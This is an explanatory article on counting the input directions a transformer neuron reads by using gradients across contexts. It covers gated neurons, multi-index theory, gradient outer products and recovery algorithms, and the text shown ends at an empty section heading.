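# Estimating a neuron's effective input directions from input gradients across contexts

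## What a neuron reads and what its input gradient measures

A neuron in an artificial neural network takes a vector of numbers as input and computes a single number, its activity. The neuron's input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of its activity with respect to the input, evaluated at a particular input. It points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the activity fastest. If the neuron only added up its inputs with fixed weights, the gradient would equal those weights at every input. In real networks, the gradient can point in different directions for different sentences. One way to study a neuron is therefore to compute its gradient on many inputs that activate it and see how many different directions appear, for example by counting clusters among the gradients or computing their rank, which is the number of dimensions they span.

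Such a count is easy to misinterpret because three quantities are similar: the number of concepts a neuron responds to, the dimension of the subspace it reads, and the number of separate directions it reads. The number of directions may exceed the dimension of the subspace, just as three arrows can point in different directions within one plane.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is where most of these questions now come up. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that the layers so far have added. A survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),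 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention head computes weights over the positions, then adds to the current position a weighted sum of linear projections of the vectors at those positions. The weights depend on the text. The neurons are in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Elhage and colleagues say that an MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

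Each neuron has a weight vector w and a bias b. For an input x, its pre-activation is the weighted sum z = w · x + b. The neuron applies a nonlinear function σ to z to get its activation, σ(z), and "activity" below means this value. The classic choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. When interpretability researchers write that a neuron "reads" a direction, they mean only that it takes the dot product of its input with that direction.

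Many newer models, among them Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use gated neurons instead. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, such a neuron has two weight vectors on its input side, and in the Llama and OLMo version its activity is

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. (Gemma uses a similar function.)

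Layer normalization rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it reaches the MLP, and some versions also subtract the mean. The vector x in the formulas above is therefore the normalized vector, not the residual stream itself.

### The gradient and its relatives

For an ungated neuron, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to x as σ′(z) w, the weight vector times the slope of the activation function at z. With ReLU, the slope is one when the neuron is active and zero otherwise.

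The gradient gives a local linearization, a linear function that approximates the neuron near one input. If g is the gradient at x and δ is a small step, the activity at x + δ is roughly the activity at x plus g · δ. The gradients of several outputs form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. *Derivatives and inverse of a linear-nonlinear multi-layer spatial vision model* (2016), a paper on models of human vision, calls these rows "local receptive fields". The name fits because it extends the receptive field of a linear sensor to a sensor whose preferred pattern changes with the background image. Jacobians are routinely computed for transformers. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports 1,000 Jacobians, one per text sample, for each of 32 layers. Each is a square matrix with 4,096 rows for the Llama and OLMo models and 2,560 for Gemma.

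A gradient is local. It measures how a small change in the input would change the neuron's activity, not what caused that activity. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 entirely because of the input. A ReLU neuron that is off also has a zero gradient, whatever its weights, so inputs that leave it off contribute nothing to a count.

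*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second kind of linearization. It freezes the normalization's scale factor, the attention weights and part of the activation function, treating them as constants during differentiation. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a Jacobian with the nonlinear factors frozen reproduces a model's output almost exactly at the input where it was computed, but not at nearby inputs. The ordinary Jacobian approximates how the output changes near that input but does not reproduce the output itself. Counts from frozen and unfrozen gradients therefore measure different things, and anyone reporting a count should state which kind of gradient they used.

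To count a neuron's input directions, we have to keep the gradients from different contexts separate, because averaging them removes the variation we want to measure. Averaging is right for some other purposes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition with its use of a concept in that context. But *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, and plots the mismatch for four open language models.

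A neuron's read directions are the fixed vectors in the chosen input space whose dot products with the input enter the neuron's computation. Changing the input along a read direction alters the neuron's activity in at least some contexts. This effect alone does not define a read direction, because an ungated neuron responds to a step along any vector that is not perpendicular to w.

### The count depends on where one takes the derivative

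An ungated neuron has one read direction, w, and every nonzero gradient with respect to its normalized input is a multiple of w. A gated neuron has two, w_gate and w_in, and its gradient is a linear combination of them, with coefficients that vary with the input. Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between these vectors in 12 models and found them close to perpendicular for most neurons, so the second direction is usually not redundant. Both vectors are available directly in the weight matrices, without computing gradients.

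If the input space is the residual stream just before normalization, even an ungated neuron's gradient changes direction from text to text. The scale factor depends on every coordinate of the stream, so it has its own derivative, which in essence removes the part of the gradient that lies along the current input, and that input differs between texts. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) found that normalization barely turned the directions they tested, so the effect may be small, but a strict rank would still count small turns as extra dimensions. Elhage and colleagues set the problem aside by merging normalization into the neighboring weights "up to a variable scaling". With the scale frozen, an ungated neuron has one direction again.

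An earlier layer is the more interesting choice of input space. Suppose first that everything between that layer and the neuron were a single linear map W. Then w · (Wx) equals (Wᵀw) · x, so the neuron would read the fixed direction Wᵀw in the earlier space. Dunefsky and Cohan use this identity to carry a direction backwards through attention heads, holding the attention weights constant. Elhage and colleagues call the corresponding matrix products "virtual weights" between distant layers.

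The map from an earlier layer to a neuron's input, however, is nonlinear. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes the derivative between two distant units as a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. A ReLU neuron that is off has slope zero, so paths through it contribute nothing. Different texts switch on different upstream neurons, so the sum varies with the text. The formula holds for networks without multiplicative units; gates and attention multiply activations together, which adds further dependence on context. A neuron with one read direction in its own input can therefore have many in an earlier layer, so the number of directions it reads depends on which input space is meant.

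### One direction, two concepts

In this example, an ungated ReLU neuron receives an input with two features. Direction a = (1, 0) is present when the text names a river, and direction b = (0, 1) is present when it contains a Python error message. We ignore all other coordinates and normalization. The neuron has weight w = a + b = (1, 1) and bias −0.5. The table shows the results for three inputs. The last column is the contribution vector, the elementwise product of gradient and input, which shows how much each coordinate added to the neuron's activity.

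| Text contains | Input | Activity | Gradient | Contribution vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a river name | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| an error message | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| both | (1, 1) | 1.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The neuron responds to both rivers and error messages, but its gradient is the same every time, so even the gradients from a million texts would form one cluster and have rank one. One is the correct number of read directions in this input space, but it undercounts the concepts, of which there are two.

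Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activity affects the model's behavior with respect to each concept. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, even if it has no natural human description. The number of concepts is therefore partly a matter of judgment, because two things that look unrelated to a person may be one thing in the model's computation, whereas the number of read directions does not depend on how people describe concepts.

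Conversely, Gerstner and Schütze describe gated neurons that "double check" for a single concept using two nearly perpendicular weight vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A gated neuron with those two weight vectors is strongly positive only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. A neuron with a single direction responds on half the plane, so using two directions makes the detector more exact. One of their examples, from the model OLMo-7B, promotes the word "well" when both weight vectors indicate that "well" is already a likely continuation, as after "Oh". They chose their examples for being interpretable, so these show that double checking happens but not how common it is.

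We can also take the river neuron's gradient with respect to s, the input one layer earlier. Suppose that an upstream ReLU neuron for rivers writes a into the stream in proportion to u₁ · s, and another for error messages writes b in proportion to u₂ · s. For now, we ignore the part of s that travels straight along the residual stream. When only the upstream river neuron is on, the gradient with respect to s is u₁. When only the error-message neuron is on, it is u₂, and when both are on, it is u₁ + u₂. The gradients now separate the two concepts, because each concept reaches the downstream neuron through a different upstream neuron. But they form three clusters in a plane, even though the downstream neuron has only two concepts.

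Restoring the direct path adds w to every gradient. The four possible gradients are then w, w + u₁, w + u₂ and w + u₁ + u₂, which normally span three dimensions in a stream with thousands. There are therefore four clusters and the rank is three, although there are still only two concepts. The rank correctly counts the readings, including the direct one, while the number of clusters counts the combinations of active upstream neurons.

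### Gradients and contribution vectors

In the table, the contribution vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), unlike the gradients, are perpendicular, so any clustering method would separate them. But the contribution vector measures something other than what a neuron reads.

Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments that grow into a total capital of 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an additional dollar would return more in the second investment. But if the amounts invested were $100,000 and $1,000, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, and most of the capital came from the first. Both rankings are right, but for different questions. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) distinguishes the two quantities by their units, which are output per unit of input for a gradient and output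 for a contribution.

A neuron's contribution vector is its weight vector multiplied elementwise by the activity of the layer below. The river neuron's weights are constant, so its contribution vectors vary only because its inputs do. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to split polysemantic neurons in image models by clustering their contribution vectors. The clusters show that the neuron becomes active through different upstream units on different images. This is a sound way to find kinds of input, but it would be a mistake to report the number of clusters as the number of read directions, because an ungated neuron has only one read direction in that input space by construction.

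Unlike gradients, contribution vectors also depend on the coordinate system in a way that matters for counting. If we turn the axes of the example by 45 degrees, a becomes (0.71, 0.71), b becomes (0.71, −0.71), and w = a + b becomes (1.41, 0). The neuron computes the same function as before, and the gradients on the two inputs are still equal. But the contribution vector is now (1, 0) for both rivers and error messages, so it no longer separates them. This is awkward in the residual stream, which, as Elhage and colleagues observe, has no privileged basis. The model would behave the same if we rotated the stream along with the matrices that read and write it. The outputs of individual neurons do have preferred axes, because the activation function acts on each one separately, so an elementwise product makes more sense there.

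A constant offset causes a similar problem. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports that gradient times input changes when all inputs shift by a constant, while the plain gradient does not. If we add 5 to both numbers of every input in the original coordinates and lower the neuron's bias to compensate, the contribution vectors become (6, 5) and (5, 6). Their cosine is 0.98, so a clustering method might well merge them.

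### Why anyone wants the count

Single neurons still matter in the study of language models, although people have long suspected that they are too muddled to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In most of their examples from a test on state capitals, turning one neuron up or down could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

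To interpret such neurons, they used automatically generated descriptions, one for each neuron and sign of activation. An earlier project had generated 20 candidates for each description and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity. The description of the state-capital neuron is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". If a neuron also responds to something unrelated, a one-line description like this will leave it out, and someone who relies on the description to audit a model will not know about it.

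A single neuron can respond to several different patterns. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which allows several descriptions per unit, shows a unit in the last layer of GPT-2 XL that responds to quantities, to personal experiences or opinions, and to indefinite articles. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the text segments that activate a neuron in an early layer of a Llama model into three patterns. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, treats this as a challenge to using neurons as units of explanation.

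All of these methods work from inputs on which the neuron was active, so they can find only what the sample contains. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of probing dataset "defines the potential concepts that can be extracted". A concept that appears once in ten million tokens will probably be missing from the strongest activations, and auditors are often looking for rare triggers.

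Gradients have an advantage here because they can reveal sensitivity to a concept that is missing from the sample. Suppose the river neuron's inputs included no error messages. Its contribution vectors would all be (1, 0), but its gradient would be (1, 1) on the first river, which shows that it is sensitive to b. However, the gradient doesn't show how to split (1, 1) into separate concepts. That vector is the sum of a and b, but also of infinitely many other pairs of vectors, so identifying the second concept requires outside knowledge of which directions carry meaning.

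Even this advantage shrinks in the earlier input space. The upstream neuron for error messages is off on river texts, so its slope is zero and u₂ appears in none of the gradients. u₂ won't appear until the sample includes a text that turns that neuron on.

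## What a set of gradients can reveal in theory

Counting a neuron's read directions is a special case of an older problem in statistics. A quantity depends on many variables, but only through a few linear combinations of them, and the statistician wants to find those combinations. The standard description of this situation is the multi-index model, for which Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, cite work going back to 1964. In symbols,

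f(x) = g(Ux)

Here x is a vector of d numbers, U is a matrix with r rows and d columns, and g is any function of r numbers. The entries of Ux are the dot products of x with the rows of U, so f depends on x only through those r numbers. If r equals d, U can be the identity matrix and every function fits the model, so the model is informative only when r is smaller than d. By convention, r is the smallest number for which such a formula exists. As a function of its normalized input, an ungated neuron fits with r = 1 and a gated neuron with r = 2.

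### Why every gradient lies in the row space

Call the rows of U u₁ to u_r, and write z_i = u_i · x for the dot product of x with row i. If we raise the coordinate x_j by a small amount, z_i changes by that amount times U_ij, the j-th entry of row i. The chain rule adds up the effects on f through all the z_i:

∂f/∂x_j = Σ_i (∂g/∂z_i) U_ij

Collecting these derivatives for all coordinates j gives the whole gradient:

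∇f(x) = Σ_i (∂g/∂z_i) u_i = Uᵀ ∇g(Ux)

The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of U. Only the weights ∂g/∂z_i depend on the input, so every gradient lies in the row space of U, the set of all weighted sums of its rows.

The gradient outer product matrix collects the gradients into one object. For each input, we multiply the gradient by its own transpose, which gives a d × d matrix, and then average over inputs (E stands for the average):

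M = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ] = Uᵀ E[∇g(Ux) ∇g(Ux)ᵀ] U

The middle matrix is r × r, so M has rank at most r. The same bound holds for an average over any finite number of texts, because the columns of that average span the same space as the sampled gradients.

The rank of M can be smaller than r. For any vector v of length one, vᵀMv is the average of (v · ∇f)², the squared slope of f along v. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, use this to interpret each eigenvalue of M as the mean squared slope of f along its eigenvector. The rank therefore falls below r exactly when f has zero slope along some direction in the row space at almost every input. This cannot happen if the inputs fill a convex region, because f would then be constant along that direction and could be written with r − 1 rows, although r is already the smallest possible number. Bruna and Hsu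 note that it is enough for the values of Ux to fill a convex region.

Gradients can miss a direction that affects a neuron's activity if the inputs don't form a convex region. Suppose the inputs fall into two separate clumps, and the activity is 1 throughout one clump and 2 throughout the other, rising smoothly in the empty space between them. The gradient is zero at every input, although the activity depends on the direction from one clump to the other. Real texts give scattered points rather than a filled region, so the rank of a neuron's sampled gradients is only a lower bound on r.

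Even a perfect estimate of M would identify only the row space of U, not its individual rows. For any invertible r × r matrix A, g(Ux) equals h(AUx), where h(z) = g(A⁻¹z). The rows of AU can differ from those of U, but they span the same space. Bruna and Hsu define the problem as estimating this row space. Defining separate read directions requires further assumptions, for example that f is a sum of functions that each depend on a single dot product.

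### A neuron that reads two directions

Let f(x) = ReLU(w₁ · x) + ReLU(w₂ · x), where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length one, and the coordinates of x are independent standard normal numbers. This is the river neuron of the previous section, with the gradient taken one layer earlier, the bias set to zero and the direct path left out. (The downstream ReLU then has no effect, because the sum is never negative.)

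The numbers w₁ · x and w₂ · x are independent, and each is positive half the time, so all four combinations of signs are equally likely. The neuron is off when both are negative, and each of the other three combinations accounts for a third of the activating inputs. As before, these three give the gradients w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂, so there are three clusters, here of equal size, although the neuron depends on only two directions.

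Averaging the three outer products gives

M = (1/3) [w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + (w₁ + w₂)(w₁ + w₂)ᵀ]

= (1/3) [2w₁w₁ᵀ + 2w₂w₂ᵀ + w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ]

M maps w₁ + w₂ to itself, so w₁ + w₂ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. It maps w₁ − w₂ to a third of itself, so w₁ − w₂ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/3. The remaining eigenvalues are zero, so M has rank two, which matches the number of input directions. But these two eigenvectors are the sum and difference of w₁ and w₂, and neither is one of the neuron's individual input directions.

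Each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. Along the sum, scaled to length one, the squared slope is 1/2 in the first two clusters and 2 in the third, which averages to 1. Along the difference, scaled the same way, it is 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which averages to 1/3. The sum has the larger eigenvalue because moving along it raises both dot products at once. Someone searching for the texts that align best with the top eigenvector would find texts that both mention a river and contain an error message, and might wrongly conclude that the neuron detects the combination.

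The eigenvectors also depend on how often the two features occur together. If they never occurred together, the gradient w₁ + w₂ would not appear, and M would be p₁w₁w₁ᵀ + p₂w₂w₂ᵀ, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two remaining clusters. Its eigenvectors are w₁ and w₂ as long as the shares differ. This works only because w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are always perpendicular, so they cannot match two read directions that meet at any other angle.

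A second function has exactly the same M. Let s and t be the sum and the difference of w₁ and w₂, scaled to length one, and let

f(x) = abs(s · x) + abs(t · x)/√3

where abs is the absolute value. Its gradient is s or −s, plus or minus t/√3, with all four combinations equally likely. The cross terms cancel in the average, which leaves M = ssᵀ + (1/3)ttᵀ, the same matrix as before. This function does read s and t. No calculation that starts from M, whether it uses the rank, the eigenvalues or the eigenvectors, can distinguish it from the neuron that reads w₁ and w₂. The individual gradients can, since they form four clusters instead of three.

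### Two contrasting functions

The rank can give the wrong number of directions. For example, if v₁, v₂ and v₃ are unit vectors in a single plane, at 120 degrees to one another, and f is the sum of ReLU(v_i · x) over the three, the rank is two because all the gradients lie in that plane, but the neuron has three input directions.

The gradients form six equally large clusters rather than three, at v₁, v₂, v₃ and their opposites. The three vectors add up to zero, so their dot products with any input also add up to zero and can never all have the same sign. At every input, either one or two of them are positive. If only the first is positive, the gradient is v₁. If the first two are, it is v₁ + v₂, which equals −v₃. A method that treats a vector and its opposite as the same direction would find three clusters. Both nonzero eigenvalues of M are 1/2, so any pair of perpendicular vectors in the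 plane will serve as eigenvectors, and the eigenvectors reveal nothing about where the three directions lie within the plane.

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, the gradients of f(x) = (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)² form no clusters. The gradient at x is 2(w₁ · x)w₁ + 2(w₂ · x)w₂, which is twice the projection of x onto the plane of w₁ and w₂. With Gaussian inputs, the gradients point in every direction in the plane equally often, and their rank is two. The function is the squared length of the projection, so it stays the same if we replace w₁ and w₂ with any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. It also equals two thirds of the sum of (v_i · x)² over three unit vectors v_i in the plane at 120 degrees to each other, so even the number of directions depends on how we write the formula. A network that computes this function has one particular set of vectors in its weights,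 but no measurement of the neuron's responses can recover which.

This freedom comes from the squares. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) presents Allan Pinkus's theorem that, in a sum of functions that each depend on one dot product, fixing the directions determines each function up to adding a polynomial. If two such sums give the same f, any direction that appears in only one of them must have a polynomial as its function, because its function in the other sum is zero. ReLU is not a polynomial, so if f is a sum of ReLUs with distinct directions, every such sum for f must include each of those directions, up to sign and length.

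### What rank and clusters identify

The table compares the four functions on inputs where they are positive.

| Function | Clusters of gradients | Rank | Nonzero eigenvalues | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(w₁ · x) + ReLU(w₂ · x) | 3 | 2 | 1 and 1/3 | 2 |
| abs(s · x) + abs(t · x)/√3 | 4 | 2 | 1 and 1/3 | 2 |
| Three ReLUs at 120 degrees | 6 | 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3 |
| (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)² | none | 2 | 4 and 4 | not determined |

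If the gradients are exact, their rank equals the dimension of the subspace that the neuron reads on the sampled inputs. The neuron must read at least that many directions to span the subspace, but if the rank is two or more, it may read any larger number.

The number of clusters shows how many different linear functions the neuron switches between. In the river example, there is one for each combination of active units. If h ReLU units with linearly independent weight vectors feed into a neuron with positive weights, and all combinations occur, there are 2ʰ − 1 different nonzero gradients. Ten units would give 1,023 clusters in a ten-dimensional subspace. The number of clusters equals the number of directions when only one unit is active at a time, so counting clusters is most reliable where upstream units are rarely active together.

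### Recovering the separate directions

Differences between gradients contain information that neither count uses. In the first example, if we move along a line from an input where only w₁ · x is positive to one where both dot products are, the gradient jumps from w₁ to w₁ + w₂. Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives the read direction w₂ by itself.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, turned this into an algorithm. They wanted to show that a company reveals its model when it publishes gradients to explain the model's decisions. The algorithm recovers a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units and no biases. The units' boundaries divide the input space into cells, and the gradient is constant within each cell. The algorithm draws a random line and uses binary search to find two nearby points on it with different gradients.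 If the points are close enough, only one boundary is likely to lie between them, so the difference between the gradients is one unit's weight vector, scaled by its output weight and with unknown sign. The algorithm repeats the search until it has found all h units, then solves a set of linear equations to determine the signs.

With probability 1 − δ, this takes on the order of h log(h/δ) queries, regardless of the input dimension d. Using only the network's outputs, the same method needs about d times as many. The theorem assumes that no two weight vectors are parallel and that all are linearly independent, but the search for the boundaries relies only on the first assumption, so it would find all three vectors at 120 degrees, up to sign. No method can recover the signs in that example, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t and the three dot products add up to zero, so reversing all three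 vectors leaves the function unchanged.

Smooth activation functions have no sudden jumps, but second derivatives can play the same role. Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, study functions of the form f(x) = Σ_i g_i(a_i · x), with m unknown directions a_i and unknown functions g_i. The gradients give only the span of the directions. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

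∇²f(x) = Σ_i g_i″(a_i · x) a_i a_iᵀ

Each term a_i a_iᵀ is a rank-one matrix. The method computes Hessians at many points, finds the space they span, and searches it for rank-one matrices, each of which gives one direction up to sign. *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (2022) applies the same idea to wide networks whose units have biases.

Fornasier and colleagues' guarantee requires linearly independent directions, functions g_i with three continuous derivatives, and gradients and Hessians that each vary enough to span m dimensions. The sum of squares fails the last condition because its Hessian is the same at every input. The Hessians therefore span one dimension instead of two, and the search cannot separate the two directions.

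Nearly identical directions set another limit. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) points out that no bounded number of queries can recover all the weight vectors if they can be arbitrarily close together. Any count of directions therefore assumes a minimum angle at which two directions are treated as distinct.

All these results concern networks with a single hidden layer, and Milli and colleagues left open whether theirs extends to deeper networks. Their algorithm also chooses its own query points. A researcher who has the model can do this too, by feeding in vectors that no text produces, but the directions found there may not affect how the neuron responds to real text.

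### Recovery from data alone

Statisticians usually face a harder version of the problem because they do not know f. They have only n pairs of an input x and a noisy output y, so they must estimate the gradients before averaging their outer products. The direct way is to fit a linear model around each point and take its slope. Bruna and Hsu explain that this fails in high dimensions because few data points lie near any given point, so an accurate estimate may take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. In principle, order dr/ε² samples are enough to find the row space to within an error ε, but the estimator that achieves this has to search through all candidate subspaces, which is generally infeasible.

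Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, avoid differentiating an estimated function. (The central mean subspace is another name for the row space of U.) They use a fact known as Stein's lemma. If x is Gaussian with center θ and variance h² in every coordinate, then

E[f(x)(x − θ)] = h² E[∇f(x)]

If the output tends to be higher when x lies to one side of θ, the function rises toward that side, and the formula turns this tendency into an average gradient around θ. The data need not come from such a Gaussian, so the method reweights each data point by the ratio of the Gaussian density to the density of the data. It estimates smoothed gradients at many random centers θ, averages their outer products, and returns the top r eigenvectors. Yuan and colleagues prove that the averaged matrix still has the full row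 space as its range, so smoothing loses no directions.

The error of the estimate shrinks as C/√n, where n is the number of samples. Earlier gradient-based methods generally converged more slowly as r grew. The result assumes that the density of the inputs is known and positive everywhere, and that the noise and the function satisfy conditions that limit extreme values. The constant C can also be large. If the d inputs are standard Gaussian and g is a polynomial of degree q, C grows as d^q, so the number of samples needed for a given error grows as d^(2q). For a quadratic function of 100 variables, that is on the order of 100 million samples.

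Other methods do better in particular settings. For Gaussian inputs, the algorithm in *The Generative Leap* (2025) recovers the row space to within ε using on the order of d^(k*/2)/ε + d/ε² samples. The number k* depends on g and measures how hard it is to detect the directions from the relationship between inputs and outputs.

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, analyze a simpler method that is closer to what people do with trained networks. They fit a predictor to the data and average the outer products of its gradients, instead of using gradients of the unknown f. The predictor is kernel ridge regression, which predicts the output at a new point from its similarity to the training points. The theorem covers polynomials g of fixed degree and inputs drawn uniformly from the vectors whose coordinates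 are each 1 or −1.

With n = d^(p+δ) samples, for δ between 0 and 1, kernel ridge regression learns essentially only the part of f of degree p or lower. The theorem shows that if this part varies along all r directions, and no single input coordinate carries too much of the row space, the top r eigenvectors of the averaged matrix converge to the row space, even while the predictions remain poor. One of the test functions depends on a single direction through a linear term and a fourth-degree term. The linear term is enough to find the direction, so the theorem applies with p = 1. For d = 100, taking n = d^1.5 means 1,000 samples, while accurate prediction by kernel ridge regression requires on the order of d⁴, or 100 million. These are growth rates, so the numbers may differ by constant factors. In experiments with 100 dimensions, the angle between the estimated and the true subspace became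 small while the prediction error was still relatively large. The experiments also suggest that the recipe works more widely than the theorem guarantees.

The methods of Yuan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both return a subspace but take its dimension r as given, so neither offers a way to count directions.

### Reading gradients off a known network

For a neuron in a network whose weights we have, most of these difficulties disappear. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient at any input, exact up to rounding error. We don't have to deal with noise, know the density, fit a predictor or assume that g is a polynomial. Someone recording from a biological neuron is in the same position as the statistician and has to work from the neuron's responses, using methods such as spike-triggered covariance.

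Constantine and Gleich study the case of a known function, with engineering simulations in mind. If the gradients never exceed a length L, the number of random inputs that guarantees an accurate estimate of the k-th eigenvalue λ_k, to within a relative error ε, is of order

(L²/(λ₁ε²)) (λ₁/λ_k)² log d

The number of gradients needed now depends on the dimension d only through its logarithm. Their rule of thumb is to sample between 2k log d and 10k log d gradients to estimate the first k eigenvalues. For ten eigenvalues in a space of 4,096 dimensions, that is about 170 to 830 gradients, which takes very little compute for a language model. They also find that the estimated subspace is most accurate when the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped is large. Small errors in the gradients shift the eigenvalues by correspondingly small amounts, so an eigenvalue that should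 be zero comes out slightly positive. Estimating the number of directions therefore requires a threshold or a continuous measure such as effective rank.

If the gradients are exact and we only want the rank, even fewer inputs may be enough. Two non-parallel gradients show that the rank is at least two. In the first example, the chance that n activating inputs all fall into the same cluster is 3/3ⁿ, which is about 1% for five inputs. *Learning the subspace of variation for global optimization of functions* (2024) gives a general bound on the number of samples needed for the smallest relevant eigenvalue to be nonzero, and notes that the calculation fails if the sampled gradients are too close to parallel.

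Even with exact gradients, the choice of inputs remains a problem. The recovery theorems assume that inputs are drawn at random from a distribution that explores every direction, such as a Gaussian, but the text given to a language model doesn't come from such a distribution. Suppose an upstream unit is on for one in 10,000 of a neuron's activating inputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing its direction even once, we need about 30,000 activating inputs, far more than the rule of thumb suggests. The factor (λ₁/λ_k)² in the formula reflects this difficulty, since a direction whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than the largest needs 10,000 times as many samples for the same guarantee.

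A small eigenvalue is also ambiguous. If a neuron has slope 1 along a direction on one input in 10,000 and slope zero on the rest, its mean squared slope along that direction is 0.0001. A slope of 0.01 on every input gives the same mean. Someone looking for a rare trigger needs to distinguish these cases, which requires the individual gradients.

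## How activation functions and gates change the gradient

Transformer neurons use only a few activation functions, and each changes a set of gradients in a predictable way. The effects are easiest to see in gradients with respect to the normalized MLP input, because there is no other nonlinearity between that input and the neuron.

### Ungated neurons

An ungated neuron's gradient is σ′(z) w, where the slope σ′(z) is a scalar. A different input can therefore lengthen, shorten or reverse the gradient, but it is always a multiple of w.

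ReLU never reverses the gradient, because its slope is never negative. GELU, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the normal density. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, and its slope is negative for any smaller z. At z = 2 the gradient is 1.09w, and at z = −1 it is −0.08w. These gradients point in opposite directions (cosine −1), so a clustering method that distinguishes a vector from its opposite would report two directions for a neuron that has only one. Swish also reverses the gradient when z is below about −1.28.

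Where the gradient reverses, a step along w does lower the activity. For example, GELU falls from −0.10 to −0.16 when z rises from −1.5 to −1.

Reversals can also make an average gradient misleading. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) averaged each neuron's gradient over many inputs and checked whether the neuron's output weight vector points with or against that average. They then repeated the comparison with the input weight vector in place of the average gradient. In the small and medium-sized GELU models they trained, the two methods agreed for 96% to 99% of neurons. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, however, the share of neurons whose output opposes their input differed by 35 percentage points between the methods. They consider this consistent with neurons that mostly operate where GELU's slope is negative.

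It is safer to handle reversals by keeping inputs with negative pre-activations and treating a vector and its opposite as one direction. Clustering on the absolute value of the cosine does this, and so does the gradient outer product matrix M, because the sign cancels when a gradient multiplies its own transpose. Keeping only inputs with positive activity would also avoid reversals, since GELU is positive only for z > 0, where its slope is at least 0.5, but it would discard negative pre-activations, which trained models use. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied three gated models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In each layer, they took the 1% of neurons whose gate pre-activations were least like a normal distribution and set only those neurons' negative pre-activations to zero. Accuracy on grammar tests fell sharply. When they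 changed the most normally distributed neurons instead, they had to alter 20% to 50% of each layer to make the models equally bad at predicting text, and grammar accuracy fell much less.

Differences in gradient length can also create false clusters, because a method based on Euclidean distance may separate long gradients from short ones on the same line. Scaling every gradient to length one prevents this, but near z = −0.75 the gradient almost vanishes, so scaling magnifies rounding error and gives an arbitrary direction. Gradients below some minimum length should therefore be dropped before scaling.

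### Before or after the activation function

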